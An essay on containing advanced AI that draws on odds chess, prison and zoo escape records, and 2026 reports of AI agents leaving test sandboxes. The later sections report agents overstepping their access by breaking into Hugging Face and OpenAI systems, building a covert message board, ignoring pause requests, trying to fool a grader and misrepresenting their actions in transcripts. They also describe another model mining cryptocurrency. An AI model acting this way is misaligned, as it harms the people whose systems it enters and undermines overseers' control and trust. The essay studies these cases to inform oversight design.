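The chances generally fell further as the gap grew, though Debate leveled off near 50%. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. All four figures also fall far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in ten thousand per year.

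A chain can help a great deal if guarding is easier than escaping. Suppose that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, that both slopes are one, and that the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. With two steps of 400 points each, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 0.76², or about 58%. Four steps raise this to 68%, but eight lower it to 65% because every step has to succeed. If Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

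These numbers are better evidence about how to design oversight than about how likely an AI is to escape. The models were role-playing an escape as instructed, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge is very different from carrying one out. In Wargames, stronger models may have gained nothing because the narrator was judging a story, where a clever plan does not have to work. The main recommendation still makes sense. People should look for forms of oversight that favor the guard from the start, as an extra queen does, and in which greater capability helps the guard more than the prisoner.

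### Moves the weaker side does not know about

Odds chess shows that a large enough head start can make up for a large capability gap when the rules are fixed and both sides know every legal move. A chess engine can find a good move that its opponent didn't expect, but it can't invent a new kind of move. Another participant in the discussion with Azulay objected that a superintelligence told to win at queen odds might simply cheat, whereas Stockfish can't edit the file that records the position or physically attack its opponent.

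Many chess beginners have lost a pawn to a rule they did not know. They move the pawn two squares, and an opposing pawn beside it captures it as if it had moved only one. The capture, called en passant, is legal, but a beginner who has never heard of it cannot plan for it. A beginner with an extra queen would still be far ahead after losing that pawn. If the unknown rule had instead allowed the opponent to remove the king on the first move, no number of extra queens would have helped.

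A head start therefore protects guards against surprises that take away only part of it. If a box has several different kinds of barrier, an unknown flaw in one is like the lost pawn, but it is more like losing the king if the flaw is in something all the barriers depend on, such as the computer that runs both the agent and its monitor.

Gaps in the guards' knowledge of the rules limit how much a head start can help, much as an argument that would persuade every gatekeeper limits the value of adding more gatekeepers. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has a decisive move outside the rules the guards know, the guards' chance of winning cannot exceed 95%, however large their head start. Once the head start is large, the guards would do better to look for the missing rules or simplify the game than to increase the head start further.

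Some parts of a box are much more like chess than others. A thick wall allows few moves, but a modern operating system has millions of lines of code, and its developers regularly learn from break-ins that it allows moves they didn't know about. A conversation with a gatekeeper has hardly any fixed rules. Allowing only a short list of moves makes the contest more like a board game, as long as the agent cannot act in any other way.

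## Prisons, guard dogs and escaped zoo animals

Real captives do not have to follow agreed rules, and people have a lot of experience holding them. In most prisons, guards and prisoners are about equally capable, while zookeepers are far more capable than their animals in most ways. We would learn the most about containing a superintelligence from cases in which the guard is far less capable than the captive, but there are hardly any.

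### Prisoners as clever as their guards

In England and Wales, 14 prisoners escaped in the year to March 2026, according to HMPPS (2026), the government's prison and probation service. *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) gives the prison population at the end of that year as 87,342, so about 1.6 in every 10,000 prisoners escaped. All 14 escaped from escorts, for example at court or in hospital, and nobody broke out of a prison. Since 2005, no more than four people have broken out in any year. Category A prisoners, whom the service holds under the tightest security, have escaped only twice in 29 years.

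The service also released 192 people by mistake, nearly 14 times as many as escaped. Staff had, for instance, miscalculated a sentence or mislaid a warrant, so these prisoners didn't need to outwit anyone to get out.

Escape rates elsewhere in Europe vary widely. Aebi and Cocco (2026) collected figures from prison administrations for the Council of Europe's *SPACE I* report and found a median of 2.4 escapes per 10,000 inmates in 2024.

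| Country | Inmates | Escapes in 2024 | From closed prisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81,599 | 1,516 | 1,357 |
| Italy | 61,916 | 124 | 16 |
| Spain | 59,279 | 60 | 1 |
| Sweden | 11,232 | 200 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 9,930 | 0 | 0 |
| Austria | 9,693 | 170 | 33 |

Sweden's overall escape rate, 178 per 10,000, is among the highest in Europe, but nobody escaped from a closed Swedish prison. Aebi and Cocco warn that countries count escapes differently, which may explain part of France's total. Even so, the table suggests that a secure prison can hold nearly all its inmates for a year.

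### Why so few get out

Prisons prevent escapes partly with physical barriers and partly by counting inmates. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Escapes* reports that escapes there have fallen to an all-time low, and lists better perimeter fences, detection systems and single entry points among the department's improvements. The security measures in Florida Statutes' *Safe operation and security of correctional institutions and facilities* include counting inmates every day at varied intervals, which makes it harder to plan an escape around the counts.

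Prisons also depend on the society around them. New Zealand has recaptured everyone who escaped in the last decade. California's corrections department says it has recaptured 99% of those who have escaped or walked away since 1977 (CDCR, 2026). In the case that prompted this announcement, staff at a prison camp caught the missing man near the camp within minutes. He had little to gain by running and a good deal to lose, because he was serving only two years for robbery and the department said it would refer him to prosecutors for possible escape charges.

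Most prisoners probably never make a serious attempt to escape, so the escape rate understates the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one prisoner in a thousand in England and Wales made a serious attempt each year, there would be about 87 attempts, and 14 escapes would be a success rate of 16%. An AI with no release date might try much more often, and the threat of a longer sentence would not deter it.

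Prison services have also had a lot of practice. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) lists 131 escapes in England and Wales in the year to March 1997 and 12 in the year to March 2025, with a total of more than 1,100 over the 30 years it covers. The service could survive those escapes and improve its defenses, but people containing a superintelligence might not survive a single escape.

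### Eighty-five nights

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that a civilian employee who ran the tailor shop smuggled hacksaw blades to them in frozen hamburger meat. They cut through the back walls of their cells. Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general’s report blasts* (2016) recounts that Sweat then spent 85 nights outside his cell working on an escape route through the tunnels below. The manhunt lasted 23 days. Searchers shot Matt dead, and a state police officer shot and captured Sweat.

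A proper count on any of those nights could have exposed the plan. AP reported that the state's inspector general found staff had been negligent about night counts, searched cells inadequately and failed to search employees' bags. These were longstanding habits. Three years after the escape, BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reported that a new investigation had found continuing security lapses at Clinton and elsewhere.

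Guards have to carry out the same dull checks every night for years, but prisoners need them to neglect those checks only for as long as the escape takes. Software that monitors an AI would at least not get bored. The tailor-shop employee is harder to replace with software. Her case is better evidence about persuasion than the box game because she was risking prison rather than a small bet. But Matt and Sweat had months of contact with her, which guards can deny to a contained agent.

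### Two orangutans and an octopus

Zookeepers are far better than their animals at planning and engineering, but not necessarily at climbing or squeezing through holes.

In 1968, keepers at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, kept finding orangutans outside their enclosure. The head keeper blamed his staff for leaving a door unlocked, until he saw an orangutan called Fu Manchu climb down into a dry moat, pull a furnace-room door slightly away from its frame and trip the latch with a piece of wire. Fu Manchu had been keeping the wire between his lip and gum.

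Another orangutan, Ken Allen, got out of his enclosure at the San Diego Zoo three times in the summer of 1985 and wandered around looking at the other animals. The zoo eventually hired rock climbers to find the enclosure's handholds and footholds, and spent about $40,000 removing them. The enclosure's designers were much cleverer than Ken Allen, but they needed climbers to find the holds he had noticed.

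Inky, an octopus at New Zealand's national aquarium, escaped in 2016 after staff left the lid of his tank slightly open. Nobody saw him go, but a wet trail suggested he had crossed the floor and squeezed into a drainpipe that led to the sea. An octopus has no bones, so it can fit through narrow holes.

These escapes show that guards can miss an exit even when they are far more capable than the animals they confine. If people can overlook an exit that an orangutan finds, they could certainly overlook one that a superintelligence would find. But zoos accept some risk of escape so that visitors can see the animals. They could have built much tighter enclosures, such as windowless concrete rooms, where Ken Allen's climbing skills would have been of little use.

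### Dogs with people behind them

Working guard dogs are less capable than people, but they don't hold people on their own. In Britain, the *Guard Dogs Act 1975* forbids the use of a guard dog that is free to roam the premises unless a capable handler is there and controlling it. The Act defines a guard dog as one that protects premises, property or a person guarding them, so the definition does not cover holding prisoners.

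Some prisons use dogs to keep people in. *Slammer Dogs* (Branson, 2000) describes an Idaho prison where 55 dogs worked in shifts between two fences, the outer one 17 feet high and topped with barbed wire. The prison also had guard towers. According to Oxford American, officers at the Louisiana State Penitentiary, known as Angola, put wolf-dog hybrids between parallel fences each evening and collected, checked and fed them in the morning. The ABA Journal reports that the hybrids were filling in for guards whose jobs the state had cut.

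Angola's hybrids come closest to replacing human guards, but they replaced only some of the guards. People still built the fences, locked the cells and would have gone after anyone who escaped. The dogs were useful because they could bite and could smell and hear better than the officers. A guard can be far less capable than a prisoner overall and still be better at noticing one particular thing. This is also a reason to put simple alarms around an AI.

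In WBRZ's *Louisiana conservatives praise ICE detention center in Angola*, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, also gives wild animals some of the credit for keeping people in. He points to the alligators and bears in the surrounding swamps and forests and says that nobody really wants to leave. But the alligators are not trying to guard anyone, and people decided to put a prison there.

A New Zealander named Ryan Blair may have come closer to the imagined dog and cave. In 2013, he was stuck for about two weeks on an island off Western Australia because, he said, a large crocodile followed him whenever he tried to leave in his small kayak. No human was keeping him there, but he had no better boat, and he got away only when a passing boatman saw his light and picked him up. His case shows that a much less capable animal can hold a person for a while if the surroundings are the main barrier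 to escape. However, he was only one person, with few tools and not much time.

Very clever people have also been held in ordinary prisons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell spent several months in Brixton Prison in 1918 for his writing against the war, and wrote *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* there. He was probably much better at logic than any of his guards, but he did not try to escape. Differences in intelligence between humans are in any case small compared with the difference between a human and a dog.

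### Small armies and large empires

People who expect a superintelligence to overpower humanity often cite historical cases of small groups defeating much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro's force of 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their advantage came partly from steel weapons, horses and ocean-going ships, but these alone were not enough. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he came back to besiege the city, he had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox had already killed a large share of the population. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending. Atahualpa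 then came to meet him with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed.

Cortés won his allies partly through his skill as a negotiator, but the epidemic and the timing of the civil war were luck. Pánfilo de Narváez had similar equipment when he marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, but only four of them survived.

None of these invaders started out confined, so their victories are better evidence about what an agent might do after escaping than about whether it could escape. Cortés's allies are probably the most relevant detail for containment. An agent that could get messages out might not need to overpower its guards if it could find people outside who already wanted the guards gone.

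Atahualpa's captivity is a closer comparison, and it suggests the opposite. He was presumably about as clever as his captors, and his empire had far more soldiers than they did. He offered to fill a room with gold in exchange for his freedom, and his subjects delivered an enormous ransom. The Spaniards kept the treasure and executed him after about eight months of captivity. Outside help is of limited use to a captive whose guards can kill him before it arrives.

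### What nobody reports

Stories like these are a biased sample, because escapes and conquests get more coverage than uneventful confinement. Inky shared his aquarium with another octopus, Blotchy, who stayed behind and is much less well known. The hunt for Matt and Sweat gave a much gloomier picture of how well prisons work than Florida's figures did. In June 2015, just after the hunt ended, WFSU (2015) reported that escapes in Florida had fallen from 172 to 93 in a year, and that 88 of the 93 were from non-secure community centers or outside work squads.

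Official prison statistics largely avoid this problem because they include the people who stay as well as those who leave. There is no comparable count for octopuses or small invading armies, so the famous cases show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

Records can also make containment look better than it is, because guards can only report the failures they know about. HMPPS first recorded 258 mistaken releases for the year to March 2025, then learned of another 54 after the reporting period had closed, even though it had a name and a file for every prisoner. If a captive could leave by copying itself, a record with no escapes might mean only that the guards had missed one.

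## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

AI developers also confine agents, mostly while training and testing them, and in 2026 several reported that an agent had escaped. The largest case began at OpenAI and ended inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The test and the box

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (a model that can run programs and react to the results) gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the filters that stop customers from using them for hacking.

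Two models took part in the attack that followed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a more restricted form. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the research model accounted for 95% of the agents.

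Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI made one deliberate exception. Agents often need standard software packages, so it let them fetch these from an internal service that could reach the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment", but it was less isolated than that suggests because the agents regularly used this service.

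### From a note to a break-in

The trouble started in training on May 8, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on files the agent could not reach because it had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note on the service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board, though, like Lampson's covert channels, it was never intended to carry messages.

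The table follows the account in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and activity on the message board |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service | An alarm went off. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
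| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got online again | No alarm led to a response |
| July 10 | Found Hugging Face login details that were already public | No alarm led to a response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
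| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The software behind the package service had flaws its maker did not know about. OpenAI closed one in early July, and within days the agents found another.

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been using a message board, although another team had seen it in late May. If each warning had given OpenAI an independent 50% chance of stopping the agents for good, the agents would have had a one-in-eight chance of getting past all three.

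OpenAI then came close to making the mistake of restarting the same agents in the same test environment. The environment had changed a little by July 7, but the agents had also changed because, according to the technical report, the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI thinks this training rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to think of doing so in July.

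### Two companies investigating one attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI that separates real threats from routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

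On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. The July 19 alarm led OpenAI's staff to files the agents had stored, which included Hugging Face credentials. By July 20, the two companies had worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

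The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but it had to rebuild a research cluster and delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The harm was small for an attack of this size, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

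The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the tests, a form of Brian Clegg's remedy for a dangerous AI, pulling the plug. But OpenAI did this eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, and an agent that had copied itself to other computers by then would have kept running.

### Seven hundred agents and a test score

OpenAI's technical report came out on August 26, alongside an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that people cannot trust. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the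 attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were fairly well organized. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that created the board was running low on its computing budget, so it handed its work to a newcomer with more computing budget left. The newcomer then assigned jobs to the others. But the agents got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

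The agents were trying to get a passing score. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and at least some of those 198 were impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, notes that the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the public description of ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

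OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the test solutions. In its August account, OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a main cause of the attack, whereas METR thinks the grader mattered more. In either case, the agents behaved much like the imagined AI that breaks out of *Super Mario Brothers* to raise its score. No one had given them a desire for freedom before they left their test environment, and neither investigation concluded that they had developed one.

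OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Omohundro had expected systems with almost any goal to acquire resources, and here the goal of scoring well on a test was enough to make agents do so.

The agents also easily recruited one another. METR looked at 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognized in their written reasoning that they had no permission. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO", although no human had authorized anything. A few agents refused and left. Carlsmith's worry that AI guards might conspire with an AI prisoner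 looks more realistic after this, since these agents cooperated without being instructed to and from sandboxes that were supposed to separate them.

METR's findings have some large gaps. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They could not question the research model. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 through July 13, which left out the first notes in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. Jackson and Ford object that a company with so much at stake got to choose its investigators and decide what they saw.

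The records are not fully reliable either. Some agents learned to misrepresent their actions in their transcripts to fool the grader. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples were small trials, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. This disagreement shows why Babcock and colleagues had counted trustworthy logs as part of containment ten years earlier.

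### Mythos and ROME

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report released with the model, describes an escape during testing. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to break out of its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox could reach only a few approved services, but the model found a way to the wider internet. The researcher learned that it had succeeded from an unexpected email.

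Press accounts sometimes leave out that the model was following instructions. Booth, for example, presents the email as a case of unauthorized access. The model then posted details of its method on several public but obscure websites without being asked, apparently to show that it had succeeded. Anthropic says this was not a full escape, because the model itself ran on a separate, better protected system and did not show that it could reach that system.

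According to the card, Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour safety check before giving Mythos Preview to its own staff, but the check missed the worst behavior, which appeared only in later use. Fewer than one in 10,000 responses involved an attempt to get around restrictions, though a rate just below that would still mean nearly 100 attempts in a million responses. Anthropic considered the model both its best-aligned and probably the riskiest it had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a beginner's because the expert takes them up harder mountains.

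The Alibaba case became widely known in March 2026, but it happened earlier. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on the company's model ROME, reports that a firewall at Alibaba's cloud service raised a burst of alarms about the computers training the model. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When they compared the times of the alarms with their own records, they found the agent was responsible. It had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer, and used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

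None of this was part of the agent's tasks or necessary for them. The researchers describe it as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, which does not explain what the agent stood to gain from mining. The case is evidence that an agent can cross its boundary without being told to, but it is poor evidence about why, because the published account is short. The firewall did at least work as a second barrier, since it detected activity that the people running the training had missed.

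### A door left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into the real systems of three organizations. In each test, the instructions had told the model that it had no internet access. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online.

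These models were let out of their test environments by mistake and did not have to break out. In another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. The model then took actions online that nobody had authorized.

Anthropic's search is unusual because it shows how many tests went without incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

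These numbers can produce very different rates. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, roughly 5,000 times lower than one in 23,500. Neither rate is the chance that an agent will escape from a closed environment, because these environments were open.

Outsiders know even less about tests at most developers. Tests that stay contained get little attention, and some escapes go unreported. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while". According to Booth, laws in California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell well below those thresholds, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it.

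### Too weak to hold, or never properly built

Some observers concluded from the Hugging Face incident that containment is already failing, long before superintelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, asked Booth what to expect of much more powerful models if people could not contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, wants stronger containment but thinks people should prepare for even the best practices to fall short. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

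Nobody had seriously tried to contain these agents. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear power plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was not truly sealed, since the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often air-gap their critical systems.

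Khlaaf is right about what the incident tested. The agents got through ordinary software with a known opening, while staff received repeated warnings. They did not cross an air gap or defeat a barrier based on mathematics or physics. They also needed many steps over several weeks, whereas the argument that one escape is enough suggests that a single lucky success would decide the outcome. Acting firmly on the June 27 alarm would probably have prevented the break-in.

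But "never seriously tried" is also a worrying explanation, because a strong sandbox gives little protection if the people who need it find it too inconvenient to build. OpenAI had more money and expertise than almost any other organization that will ever need one. It knew it was testing agents for skill at breaking into computers, and it had removed other safeguards to do so, which meant that containment depended mostly on the sandbox. It still chose a sandbox with an opening because the opening was useful.

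Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for barriers made of complicated software. The agents were far from superintelligent, but they were good enough at finding software flaws to discover several that the software's makers had missed. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain control across several groups of servers. More capable agents will probably find more such flaws, and find them faster. The argument applies much less to a box without a network connection, which these agents never faced.

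The incident therefore supports the claim that containment is unreliable, at least as leading companies practiced it in mid-2026, but it is far from enough to show that containment is hopeless.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, which shows that this opening was not essential. It now runs risky code on separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for a model to escape. It also locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

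OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It had already used such monitoring elsewhere, but not on the tests in July. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the test in June to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false.

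OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate partly reflects hindsight, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

The company is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, so that they have less reason to leave their test environments. In a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software included in customers' versions. These protections help least in tests that deliberately omit them to find the limits of a model's abilities.

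### Limited ability as a safeguard

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that misalignment is one of three threats covered in the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR reviewed this part of the report in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. METR based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

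If METR is right, much of the present safety comes from the capability gap rather than from strong containment. That protection weakens as models improve, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.
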